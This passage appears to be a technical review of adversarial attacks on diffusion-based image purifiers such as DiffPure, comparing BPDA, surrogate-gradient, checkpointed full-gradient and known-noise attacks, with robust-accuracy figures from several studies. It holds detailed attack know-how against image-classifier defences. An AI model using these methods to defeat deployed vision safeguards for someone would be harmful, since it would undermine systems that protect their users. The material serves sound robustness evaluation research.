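BPDA was an even weaker attack. In Lee and Kim's test, DiffPure scored 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% under PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients. The same switch of attack lowered the score of Yoon and colleagues' purifier from 66.91% to 33.48%, and GDMP, a guided purifier, dropped further than DiffPure. DISCO, which restores each pixel's colour with a neural network but without diffusion, dropped from 47.18% to zero. BPDA ran for only 100 steps, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

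Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attribute BPDA's weakness against diffusion purifiers to its use of the identity function on the backward pass. They mapped how several purifiers alter a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression left it nearly intact, but diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes. The identity function is therefore a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier, although it is reasonable for a filter.

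A map of how the output differs from the input is only indirect evidence, because an attack depends on the purifier's derivative. A purifier could return an image that looks like the original and still respond very differently to small changes. The Gaussian example that Nie and colleagues used to check their adjoint gradient shows how this can happen. If the clean data are single numbers with variance σ₀², the fraction of a small change to the input that survives purification is

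σ₀²·α(t*) / ( 1 − α(t*) + σ₀²·α(t*) )

At a depth of 0.1, α(t*) is about 0.9. About 90% of the change then survives if σ₀² is 1, but only about 8% if σ₀² is 0.01. An attacker using BPDA assumes that all of it survives in both cases. Real images vary a lot in some respects, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as the fine differences between neighbouring pixels. If a diffusion purifier similarly removes more of a change where images vary little, the attacker uses much of the permitted perturbation on changes that the purifier will remove.

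Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from attacks on ImageNet-style images with a perturbation limit of 4/255. They built every perturbation on a purifier with just three denoising steps, then tested it on other purifiers without using those purifiers' gradients. BPDA with EOT, which replaces the denoising steps with the identity in the backward pass, succeeded on 77.6% of images against a simple averaging filter and 54.2% against JPEG compression, but only 15.8% against DiffPure. An attack that differentiated through the three steps succeeded on 63.6% against DiffPure. Both attacks used the same short purifier, perturbation limit and number of steps, so most of the difference probably comes from the backward pass. The result also supports Lee and Kim's method, because it shows that perturbations found with a very short purifier can work against the full one.

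### Other classifiers, limits and datasets

The drop on CIFAR-10 was similar for the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier. DiffPure scored 51.13% with it under PGD+EOT and surrogate gradients, compared with the published 71.29%. Lee and Kim also tested DiffPure on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that Nie and colleagues had not used. The defended classifier labelled 97.85% of unattacked SVHN images correctly but only 34.30% of attacked ones.

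The same method found no drop under another common limit, ℓ₂, which restricts the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each colour value. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% on CIFAR-10 with this length limited to 0.5, and Lee and Kim measured 79.45%. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits a length of about 1.7 on the same scale, more than three times as much. At the depth DiffPure uses for ℓ₂ attacks, the largest permitted perturbation shifts the noised image by about four standard deviations of the noise, compared with about ten under the ℓ∞ limit. Using a better gradient can therefore strengthen the attack less, though a stronger attack might still lower the result.

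On ImageNet, DiffPure's robust accuracy with the ResNet-50 classifier fell only slightly, from the published 40.93% to 38.71%. The 2.2-point drop is within the sampling error, but it left DiffPure about level with the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Lee and Kim's comparison, which scored 39.11%.

This is weak evidence that DiffPure is more robust on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because Lee and Kim used a much weaker attack on ImageNet, with 20 PGD steps instead of 200. ImageNet images also take more memory, which limited the attacks in their supplementary ImageNet experiments to ten network calls. DiffPure's depth of 0.15 corresponds to about 150 denoising steps, so under the same limit, the surrogate would have had to replace every fifteen steps with one. On CIFAR-10, surrogates that short gave noticeably weaker attacks.

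A supplementary experiment suggests how much this could matter. A purifier with 200 noising steps had 19.84% accuracy against an attack that also used 20 PGD steps. This purifier was not DiffPure, and its clean accuracy was 64.80%, compared with DiffPure's 71.48%. But the result shows that even an attack with 20 PGD steps can succeed on most ImageNet images when conditions favor the attacker.

### Recommendations

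Lee and Kim recommend testing diffusion purifiers with PGD+EOT rather than AutoAttack. They say the attacker should differentiate directly through the whole defence if memory allows, and otherwise use a surrogate gradient rather than the adjoint method. They also advise developers who have tested a purifier only with BPDA to test it with direct gradients. Croce and colleagues had already recommended largely the same approach for test-time defences in general. Lee and Kim add the surrogate gradient for purifiers too long to differentiate in full.

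The surrogate needs to be chosen with care because it affects the measured robust accuracy. When Lee and Kim attacked their own multi-step purifier with six different surrogates, its robust accuracy ranged from 55.82% to 62.73%, and they reported the lowest figure. Trying several surrogates is slow. They estimated that a single experiment with 30 network calls per purification, 200 PGD steps and 20 gradients per step would take almost ten days on one A100, a data-centre graphics card.

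Lee and Kim treated memory as a fixed limit on the number of steps an attacker could differentiate through, although an attacker can avoid that limit by recomputing intermediate results.

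## Full gradients by recomputation: DiffAttack and parallel tests, 2023 to 2024

Gradient checkpointing lets an attacker compute the full gradient through all of DiffPure's denoising steps on an ordinary graphics card. The attacker stores only the image at each step and recomputes everything else when it is needed. Engineers had trained deep networks this way since at least 2016. In 2023, *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li) and *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues) used the technique to attack diffusion purifiers. Their published figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 were between 44% and 47%, close to the 46.84% that Lee and Kim had already reported using surrogate gradients.

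### How checkpointing works

Whereas ordinary backpropagation keeps the network's internal results for every step at once, checkpointing keeps them for only one denoising step at a time:

1. The attacker runs the whole purifier forwards and stores the image at the start of each step, but none of the network's internal results.
2. Backpropagation through the classifier gives g, the gradient of the error with respect to the purified image.
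3. The attacker takes the stored image x from the start of the last denoising step and runs that single step again, this time keeping the internal results.
4. Backpropagation through this one step turns g into the gradient with respect to x. The attacker then frees the memory.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 for each earlier denoising step, and finally carries g back through the noising formula to the input image.

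The update in step 4 is the chain rule,

g ← J(x)ᵀg

where J is now the matrix of derivatives of the whole step's output with respect to its input. To get the product without building J, Kang and colleagues multiply each value of the recomputed output by the matching value of g, add up the products and differentiate the sum.

Unlike the adjoint method, checkpointing uses the image the purifier actually produced, so its gradient is the exact derivative of the computation under attack, apart from rounding. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) checked that their checkpointed gradients matched ordinary ones to within about one part in a million. Such checks are worthwhile because researchers later found errors in published checkpointing code.

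Storing the images takes little memory. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which take up about 12 kilobytes at the usual 32-bit precision, so a hundred images need just over a megabyte. Kang and colleagues measured the memory and time needed to compute one gradient on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, using a graphics card with 49 gigabytes of memory.

| Denoising steps | Ordinary backpropagation, memory (GB) | Checkpointing, memory (GB) | Ordinary backpropagation, time (s) | Checkpointing, time (s) |
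|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 2.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 38.8 | 2.8 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 30 | out of memory | 2.9 | – | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | out of memory | 3.9 | – | 85.81 |

Ordinary backpropagation needed about 1.8 gigabytes more memory for each extra step between 5 and 15 steps. At that rate, 100 steps would need more than 180 gigabytes.

Checkpointing runs each denoising step forward twice, so it should be slower. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the second forward pass adds about a third to the total time. Kang and colleagues measured almost no difference, but Du and colleagues found that checkpointing doubled the time on a different kind of purifier.

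The adjoint method is no faster either, because it also calls the network again at every step of the backward pass. On the same hardware, Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes to attack one image through DiffPure with checkpointing and 23 minutes with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack took about 4 minutes, and this speed is its main remaining advantage.

### DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues presented DiffAttack at the 2023 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. They built it on AutoAttack's code, using 100 iterations and averaging 20 gradients at each. The table compares their results with those Nie and colleagues had published using adjoint gradients.

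| Test | Classifier | Published robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under DiffAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64 | 46.88 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29 | 45.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58 | 64.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 80.60 | 70.31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 40.93 | 28.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39 | 31.25 |
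| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 43.18 | 32.81 |

Besides checkpointing, DiffAttack adds a second loss for the attacker to maximise, which Kang and colleagues call the deviated-reconstruction loss. The purifier passes through each noise level twice, once while adding noise and once while removing it, and this loss measures the distance between the two images at the same level. The attacker averages the distance over levels spaced evenly through the process and maximises the classifier's error plus this average, weighted by λ. Kang and colleagues worried that the classifier's gradient would vanish or explode when backpropagated through so many network calls. The added loss also acts at intermediate steps, from which gradients pass through fewer calls to reach the input. They prove that a large gap between the distributions of noised and denoised images implies large errors in the diffusion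 model, though this does not guarantee that the classifier will get the label wrong.

It is unclear how much of the drop from 70.64% to 46.88% came from this loss. Kang and colleagues tried three values of λ on CIFAR-10 and measured 54.69% robust accuracy at 0.1, 46.88% at 1 and 53.12% at 10. They never set λ to zero, which would have left the classifier's error as the only target. Their other experiment on the loss only compared different places to apply it. DiffAttack's third change from the attack by Nie and colleagues is that it keeps working on images the classifier already mislabels, so a chance misclassification after one purification doesn't end the search. The published ablations don't separate the effects of these three changes.

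Even the eight-point difference between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 may be partly chance. Kang and colleagues state that they used 512 images and averaged over three seeds. But all 15 robust accuracies in their main results for DiffAttack correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128, which would be very unlikely with 512. If the real sample was 128 images, the standard error of each figure near 50% is 4.4 points instead of 2.2.

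Du and colleagues go further and dispute that DiffAttack used full gradients at all. They read its code as still using the adjoint method to attack DiffPure. If they are right, the drop on DiffPure came from the added loss and the other changes to the attack, not from checkpointing. They also argue that the added loss makes the gradient approximate. This is less convincing, because the derivative of the combined objective is still exact, although following it may not be the fastest way to increase the classifier's error.

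They also question how DiffAttack counted failures. When they ran it on DiffPure and purified the saved images again, the classifier labelled 55.49% correctly. They warn that counting an image as broken the first time a random purification fails during the search makes an attack look too strong. The 46.88% may therefore understate accuracy after a single purification of the final image, and it is weak evidence about full gradients in either case.

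### Full gradients without the added loss

Better evidence comes from attacks that used checkpointing but targeted only the classifier's error. Chen and colleagues compared DiffPure with their own defence, which uses a diffusion model as the classifier. The first version of their paper reported 53.52% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-70-16 classifier, and they attributed the drop from 71.29% to exact gradients and a suitable step size. The version published in 2024 reported 44.53% on 512 images, using 200 PGD steps of size 1/255 and averaging 10 gradients at each step. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 90.97% in both versions, so the nine-point difference probably came from the attack settings. This suggests that an attack with exact gradients can still be weak if its other settings are poorly chosen.

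Chen and colleagues used ten gradients per step to save time, but that is few for a defence as random as DiffPure. They computed the gradient repeatedly for each of 100 images and compared the directions. They estimated that an attacker would need to average more than 640 of DiffPure's gradients to get a direction as consistent as a single gradient from their own classifier.

In Appendix B, *ADBM* criticises the surrogate attack for not computing the full gradient, and the first checkpointed attack by Chen and colleagues for using too few steps or too few random runs. Its own test combined checkpointing with 200 PGD steps and 20 gradients per step, and repeated the attack three times on 512 images. DiffPure scored 45.83% ± 1.27. The classifier was probably WideResNet-70-16, since the table's comparison figures are the published ones for that network.

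Two more tests in *ADBM* suggest that this attack was close to the limit of what PGD can achieve. Averaging 40 gradients instead of 20 gave 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps to 400 gave 46.16%. Both differences from the original result are well within the variation between runs. The estimate of 640 gradients therefore seems too high for a long attack, probably because the random errors in successive steps partly cancel.

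All of these attacks reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 45% without using the deviated-reconstruction loss. The loss may have strengthened DiffAttack, and researchers later re-tested it separately.

Chen and colleagues also found that the attacks succeeded because part of the perturbation survived purification and misled the classifier, not because the diffusion model produced an object of a different class. They therefore blame DiffPure's poor robustness largely on the classifier, which had not been trained against such perturbations.

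They also tested DiffPure against an attack that slightly warps the image instead of changing colour values. DiffPure's robust accuracy was only 12.89%, though four classifiers adversarially trained against ordinary perturbations did worse, scoring between 2.93% and 5.27%.

### The number of denoising steps and fresh noise

Once the full gradient was practical to compute, researchers could test whether a long, random denoising process makes a purifier more robust. *ADBM* varied the number of denoising steps while keeping the noising at 100 steps, and attacked both the random and the deterministic versions.

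| Denoising steps | Robust accuracy, random | Robust accuracy, deterministic | Clean accuracy, random | Clean accuracy, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.83 | 41.21 | 90.49 | 93.50 |
| 10 | 41.02 | 41.02 | 84.77 | 92.18 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 42.16 | 68.75 | 92.38 |
| 1 | – | 41.41 | 17.58 | 91.80 |

A deterministic purifier with a single step was as robust as one with a hundred. DiffPure's long computation had made attacks require more computing resources without making adversarial examples rarer. Random denoising did need many steps, but with fewer steps its clean accuracy fell along with its robust accuracy, which suggests that short random denoising damages the image.

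*ADBM* also reports a robust accuracy of 42.16% in its appendix for a purifier with 100 noising steps, but this is the deterministic version with five denoising steps, not DiffPure as published. Increasing the noising to 150 steps raised this purifier's robust accuracy to 49.02% and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. With random denoising, Chen and colleagues instead saw robust accuracy fall from 44.53% to 40.62% when the noising depth increased from 0.1 to 0.125.

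In the original evaluation, deterministic denoising scored almost 31 points lower than random denoising. Under full gradients with 100 steps, the gap is less than five points. The random result fell by about 25 points, while the deterministic result hardly changed, even though the tests probably used different classifiers. Most of the apparent benefit of fresh noise therefore came from the weakness of the original attack. Its adjoint gradient seems to have worked reasonably well on the deterministic version but failed on the random one.

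### A later check on diffusion and Langevin purifiers

In May 2026, Du and colleagues repeated the full-gradient test with DiffPure and the smaller WideResNet-28-10 classifier. They used 100 attack steps, 20 gradients per step and a fixed sample of 510 CIFAR-10 images. When they purified each final image once, DiffPure scored 43.53% against PGD and 45.69% against AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD.

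They also averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each saved image. Clean accuracy rose from 88.82% to 93.33%, but robust accuracy under PGD fell slightly, to 41.76%. Averaging reduces the randomness in each prediction, which raises accuracy on images that most purifications restore to the right label and lowers it on images that most purifications fail to restore.

Chance has a large effect on the results of small tests. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times, and with one purification per image DiffPure scored 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. The ten-point spread came entirely from the random numbers used in the attack and the purifier. All three scores are also above the 43.53% for the larger sample, which shows how much the choice of 60 images can matter.

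The same framework had a far greater effect on a purifier that uses Langevin sampling. That purifier uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns low energy to realistic pictures, and takes 1,500 small random steps towards images with lower energy. Its developers had reported 54.9% robust accuracy, but they had tested it only with BPDA because differentiating through so many steps took too much memory. Du and colleagues measured 8.43% under PGD with full gradients.

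This was a retrained version of the purifier, however. Each Langevin step already contains a gradient of the energy network, so an attacker has to differentiate that network twice. The original network was piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and a full-gradient attack gives the attacker nothing more than BPDA does. Du and colleagues replaced the linear pieces with smooth curves. The retrained purifier still scored 49.80% under BPDA, with outputs averaged over 50 purifications, so the change had not weakened it much against that attack. DiffPure's diffusion network is already smooth and needed no such change, yet it kept more than 40% robust accuracy. Its remaining robustness is therefore less likely to be an artefact of missing gradients, although a stronger attack could still reduce it.

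### Do full gradients beat surrogate gradients?

The table lists the tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Each test, with the possible exception of DiffAttack's, purified every final image once.

| Test | Classifier | Attack steps | Gradients per step | Images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, surrogate | WideResNet-28-10 | 200 | 20 | 512 | 46.84 |
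| Kang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 | 20 | 512 stated | 46.88 |
| Du and colleagues, PGD | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 | 20 | 510 | 43.53 |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate | WideResNet-70-16 | 200 | 20 | 512 | 51.13 |
| Kang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 20 | 512 stated | 45.31 |
| Chen and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 200 | 10 | 512 | 44.53 |
| *ADBM* | WideResNet-70-16 (probably) | 200 | 20 | 512 | 45.83 |

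With the smaller classifier, the full gradient lowered robust accuracy by at most 3.3 points, and two separate samples of about 512 images can easily differ by that much. With the larger classifier, the gap is between 5.3 and 6.6 points, which is about where sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. Since *ADBM* and Chen and colleagues got nearly the same figure, the full gradient probably makes the attack a little stronger. The improvement is small compared with the 24 points by which Lee and Kim had already lowered the published 70.64%.

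Du and colleagues also ran the surrogate attack on their own 510 images, which avoids the error from comparing different samples. DiffPure scored 50.39%, nearly seven points above its result under their full-gradient attack. But clean accuracy was only 80.00%, compared with 88.82% in the full-gradient test, and they attribute the difference to the shortened denoising. They therefore seem to have tested the surrogate attack against a purifier with fewer denoising steps, whereas Lee and Kim used all 100. Their rerun of the adjoint attack is also hard to reconcile with Lee and Kim's result, because DiffPure scored 88.33% on 100 images, 14 points higher than Lee and Kim had found. The older attacks may have been weaker as Du and colleagues implemented them.

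The difference is larger on ImageNet. Lee and Kim measured 38.71% with the ResNet-50 classifier. Kang and colleagues measured 28.13%, and Du and colleagues measured 24.00% with 50 attack steps on 100 images. Sampling error can't easily explain a gap of 10 to 15 points, even with samples this small. The full gradient may not account for the whole gap, because Lee and Kim used only 20 attack steps. Still, both later results put DiffPure well below the 37.89% of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the original comparison.

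Full gradients also lowered DiffPure's scores on CIFAR-10 for ℓ₂ perturbations of length 0.5. With WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure had still scored 79.45% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, but Kang and colleagues reported 64.06% and Du and colleagues 70.00%. With the larger classifier, Chen and colleagues found 72.65%, compared with the published 80.60%.

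## Experiments that fix the random noise

Under full-gradient attacks, DiffPure still labels about 45% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the bare classifier labels none correctly. This may be because denoising removes enough of the perturbation, or because the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the purifier draws its noise. Two research groups tested these explanations by giving the attacker the exact noise in advance. On purifiers built like DiffPure, one group measured 16.8% robust accuracy and the other 23.7%.

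### An attacker who knows the noise

A purifier's output depends on the image x and on all the random numbers it draws during noising and denoising, written ξ here. An attacker using PGD+EOT doesn't know ξ and looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the average error over all possible noise:

max over δ of E_ξ[ L(x + δ, ξ, y) ]

Liu and colleagues instead gave the attacker the same ξ that the purifier would use in the final test. The purifier then behaves like a deterministic function, and the attacker solves

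max over δ of L(x + δ, ξ, y)

for that one ξ. The attacker no longer needs to average, because each gradient belongs to the computation that will decide the result. This goes beyond the usual assumption of full access.

The tested purifier follows DiffPure's procedure and noising depth but uses a smaller diffusion network. The attack ran for 20 PGD steps on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, with full gradients.

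| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (PGD+EOT, 10 gradients per step) | 47.27 |
| Initial noise only | 45.41 |
| Denoising noise only | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

Robust accuracy fell by only 2 points when the attacker knew the initial noise and by 12 when the attacker knew the denoising noise, but it fell by 30 when the attacker knew both. Because the combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, it makes little sense to credit each stage with a fixed share of the robustness.

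A second purifier denoised deterministically, so the initial noise was its only source of randomness. Its robust accuracy was 42.19% under PGD+EOT and fell almost to zero when the attacker knew the initial noise. Both purifiers add the same kind of initial noise, so if that noise simply masked the perturbation, both should have kept similar robust accuracy when the attacker knew the noise.

Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness, and that the purifiers' ability to remove perturbations can be weak. They did not run the known-noise attack on DiffPure or the guided purifier GDMP, but they did test both against an attacker who averaged gradients over the noise. Using ten gradients per step instead of one lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96% and GDMP's from 53.13% to 40.97%.

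Some drop was inevitable in the known-noise test. An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each draw of noise does at least as well as one who must choose a single perturbation for all of them:

max over δ of E_ξ[ L ] ≤ E_ξ[ max over δ of L ]

This holds for any random defence, so only the size of the drop is informative. A drop of 30 points out of 47 means most of this purifier's robustness depended on the attacker not knowing the noise.

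### Why averaging finds a weaker attack

Liu and colleagues found that averaging more gradient samples made the PGD+EOT perturbation more similar to the known-noise one and lowered robust accuracy, but both effects levelled off. When they plotted the classifier's error around 128 images, it rose steeply in the direction of the known-noise perturbation and much more gently in the PGD+EOT direction. These results suggest that random noise does more than make the attacker's gradient estimates imprecise, which enough averaging would fix. Even an accurate average gradient can point away from the best direction for a particular draw of noise.

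In another experiment, the attacker knew 128 possible sets of noise and followed the average gradient over all of them. The error rose much less than when the attacker targeted a single known set. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that no single direction works for all noise. But the attack had only one step, and they measured the classifier's error rather than how many labels changed. Longer PGD+EOT attacks, where the attacker also doesn't know which noise will be used, still succeed on about half of the images.

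### Distances to the clean images

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) first checked whether purification brings attacked images closer to the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, the purified images were more than three times as far from the originals as the attacked images were, although Nie and colleagues had written that DiffPure's purified images match the clean ones. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the average ℓ₂ distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any single value rose from 0.031 to 0.316. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Distances also grew on ImageNet, about fivefold in ℓ₂.

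After purification, images with random noise of the same size as the attack ended up almost equally far from the originals, at 3.60, so the attack itself did not cause the increase in distance. Purification brought images closer to the originals only when the random noise was at least about four times as large. The distance theorem in the DiffPure paper allows for an increase at smaller noise sizes.

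Being farther from the original doesn't make a purified image harder to classify. The classifier still labelled about 86% of purified clean images correctly, so most of the changes must be to details that have little effect on its output. The finding rules out the explanation that purification provides robustness by bringing the image closer to the original.

Liu and Wei also tested the idea behind DiffPure's divergence theorem, that purification works by making the distribution of attacked images more like that of clean ones. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images through the features a neural network extracts from them. Purification brought the two sets closer, but a smaller distance did not predict greater robustness. After 150 denoising steps, a purifier that skipped the initial noising had a distance of 0.201 and a robust accuracy of 43.0% against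 known noise. A purifier with deterministic denoising had a smaller distance, 0.148, but a robust accuracy of only 15.6%.

The noise affected the purified image far more than the perturbation did. Purifying one image repeatedly with different noise produced changes with an average correlation of only 0.22. Keeping the noise fixed and varying the perturbation gave a correlation of 0.93. Randomly perturbed copies of an image started at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre, and purification with fixed noise reduced this to 0.24. The purifier therefore shrinks differences between nearby images by about three quarters, but the purified images cluster around a new image that depends on the noise.

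### Robust accuracy with fixed seeds

Liu and Wei controlled the randomness by calculating a separate random seed for each image and each noising or denoising step. Every purification of the same image therefore used the same noise, both during the attack and in the final test, although the noise differed between images. They proposed this technique in an earlier, 2023 version of their paper, independently of Liu and colleagues.

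Their CIFAR-10 purifier used the same type of diffusion model as the previous study, with 100 noising and 100 denoising steps. They attacked 1,000 images with 40 steps of PGD, using full gradients. A full-gradient attack on ImageNet would have taken too long, so they used BPDA on 200 images instead.

| Test | Noise unknown, one gradient per step | Noise unknown, 15 gradients per step | Noise known |
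|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, BPDA | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

The bare CIFAR-10 classifier scores about zero under attack, so purification adds about 23.7 percentage points when the attacker knows the noise. Liu and Wei contrast the 23.7% with the roughly 70% that Nie and colleagues published and the roughly 46% that later groups found with EOT. Liu and Wei's own 59.3% is a more direct comparison because it comes from the same purifier and images.

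That 59.3% is much higher than other groups' figures with averaged gradients, which suggests that the attack was fairly weak. Each PGD step was only a thirtieth of the perturbation limit, so a colour value could move by at most 1.3 times the limit over 40 steps, compared with five times the limit over 20 steps in the attack by Liu and colleagues. The small steps may also explain why the known-noise result is seven points above their 16.80%, since the two studies used very similar purifiers and both took images from the start of the test set. The 29.5% on ImageNet is even less reliable as a measure of true robustness, because BPDA is a poor attack on diffusion purifiers.

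Perturbations made for one draw of noise rarely worked on another. When Liu and Wei attacked with one fixed seed and tested with a different one, robust accuracy was 77.4%. Perturbations made for different seeds had a correlation of 0.08. A PGD+EOT perturbation had a higher but still low correlation of 0.17 with the perturbation made for known noise.

They explain this with a geometric model in which a perturbation succeeds if it goes far enough in one direction, whatever it does in other directions. For a purifier, that direction changes with the noise. The model predicts that an attack will work better the more closely it matches the known-noise perturbation. Their results follow this pattern for attacks whose correlation with that perturbation is up to about 0.2, but they had no attacks with correlations between 0.2 and a perfect match.

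### What accounts for the remaining robustness

Liu and Wei attribute the robustness that remains under known noise to the shrinking of differences between nearby images, which they call compression. They define the compression rate of a perturbation η as

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier with fixed noise. A rate of 0.25 means that a quarter of the perturbation's length survives. They averaged the rate over random perturbations, which requires no gradients, and compared it with robust accuracy at several noising depths.

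| Noising steps | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, noise known (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 |

The same relationship held for purifiers with deterministic denoising and for purifiers that skipped the initial noising. At 100 steps, deterministic denoising had a compression rate of 0.281 and a score of 10.9%, while skipping the initial noising had a rate of 0.195 and a score of 34.9%.

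This happens because compression makes the attacker's limit smaller. At a rate of 0.231, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to roughly 1.8/255 by the time it reaches the classifier, which is still enough to change the label of most images. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the bare classifier could withstand and used this to predict each purifier's robust accuracy. The predictions for the three purifiers at 100 steps were 26.0%, 10.6% and 40.9%, against measured values of 23.7%, 10.9% and 34.9%.

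The noising formula shrinks a perturbation by only about 5%, so most of the compression happens during denoising. The denoising network removes changes that would make an image look unnatural and largely preserves those that resemble ordinary variation between images. The compression rate is an average over random changes, but an attacker can choose changes that survive, which may be why two of the three predictions were too high. On ImageNet, the method predicted 42.2% for a purifier of the type that scored only 29.5% under BPDA with known noise, so it can't yet replace an attack.

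### An earlier test with the opposite conclusion

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had already tested DiffPure with a fixed seed in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They concluded that most of its robustness did not come from randomness. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, DiffPure scored 88% with its usual randomness and 67% when it used the same noise every time. Alternating between two sets of noise raised the score to 83%.

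These figures are much less informative than the later ones. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, whose adjoint gradients produce a weak attack. Accuracy under their attack on the random version was 88%, nearly as high as DiffPure's clean accuracy, so the attack had almost no effect. An attack that weak can also miss most of the vulnerable images when the noise is fixed. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only source of randomness, although DiffPure normally adds fresh noise at every denoising step. If that noise still varied, their test resembled the one in which Liu and colleagues revealed only the initial noise and saw little change.

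### Randomness as a legitimate part of the defence

An attacker normally cannot know what noise a deployed purifier will draw. The known-noise results therefore help explain where the robustness comes from, but they do not replace the figure of about 45% for DiffPure under full-gradient attacks. The noise could play a role similar to a cipher's key, and a cipher is not considered broken because someone with the key can read the message.

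Liu and Wei describe the robustness that comes from randomness as gradient masking. This is debatable, because masking hides adversarial examples that exist, and a perturbation that works for only one draw of noise is of little use against a purifier that draws new noise each time. They also call PGD+EOT a mismatched attack because it targets the average over many draws but is tested on only one, although an attacker who cannot predict the noise has to target that average. Masking would still be a problem if some perturbations worked for most draws and PGD+EOT failed to find them, but a test with known noise cannot show whether this happens.

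Some researchers tune the randomness. *Purify++* (2023) adjusts its strength and reports a significant improvement. Liu and colleagues added extra random steps to DiffPure's denoising, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. But they averaged only ten gradients per step in both tests, and a noisier purifier needs more averaging, so the gain may partly reflect a weaker attack. Without the extra steps, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 48.93% when they used 200 attack steps and 20 gradients per step. Developers who count randomness as part of a defence therefore need to show that it still helps when the attacker averages more gradients and takes more steps.

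The noise also has to be unpredictable. Computers usually generate it from a seed, and Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns the seed or the generator's initial state can reproduce every draw. Researchers often fix the seed to make experiments repeatable, which would remove the noise's protection if an attacker discovered the seed.

Even truly unpredictable noise gives limited protection if the attacker can try again. Lucas and colleagues consider someone who submits the same attacked image repeatedly and needs only one wrong label. If the purifier leads to the right label with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so N times in a row is

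p^N

If a randomised defence has a 90% chance of labelling an image correctly on each submission, the chance of ten correct labels in a row is only 35%. A deterministic purifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the image. For this reason, Lucas and colleagues advise developers to avoid randomness where possible, and otherwise to also test a deterministic version of the defence.

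## DiffHammer and counting the worst of several purifications, 2024

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a new attack and a stricter counting rule to measure how well diffusion purifiers resist an attacker who can resubmit the same image. They purified each attacked image ten times and counted it as broken if the classifier mislabelled any of the ten results. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.66% by this rule, about half the figure other groups had measured by purifying each final image once. Most of that difference comes from the counting rule, because the classifier labelled 42.54% of the individual purifications correctly under the same attack.

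### What one purification leaves out

Each attacked image has some probability p of getting a wrong label after a random purification. Kang and colleagues describe the result as a Bernoulli draw. The single-purification rule uses one draw per image. Over hundreds of images, this gives a good estimate of average accuracy, but it provides very little information about p for any particular image.

Suppose purifiers A and B both have 50% robust accuracy. With A, half of the images always get the right label and the other half never do. With B, every image gets the right label half of the time. If an attacker submits each image ten times, half of the images still get the right label every time with A, but only about one in a thousand do with B.

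Under the worst-of-N rule, the probability that an image counts as broken is

1 − (1 − p)^N

An image that gets a wrong label in 30% of purifications counts as broken 30% of the time under the single-purification rule and 97% under worst-of-10. If the purifier takes a majority vote over ten purifications, which fails when six or more are wrong, the image counts as broken 5% of the time. The table also shows an image that rarely fails and one that usually does.

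| Wrong labels per purification | Broken under the single-purification rule | Broken under worst-of-10 | Broken under a majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 5% |
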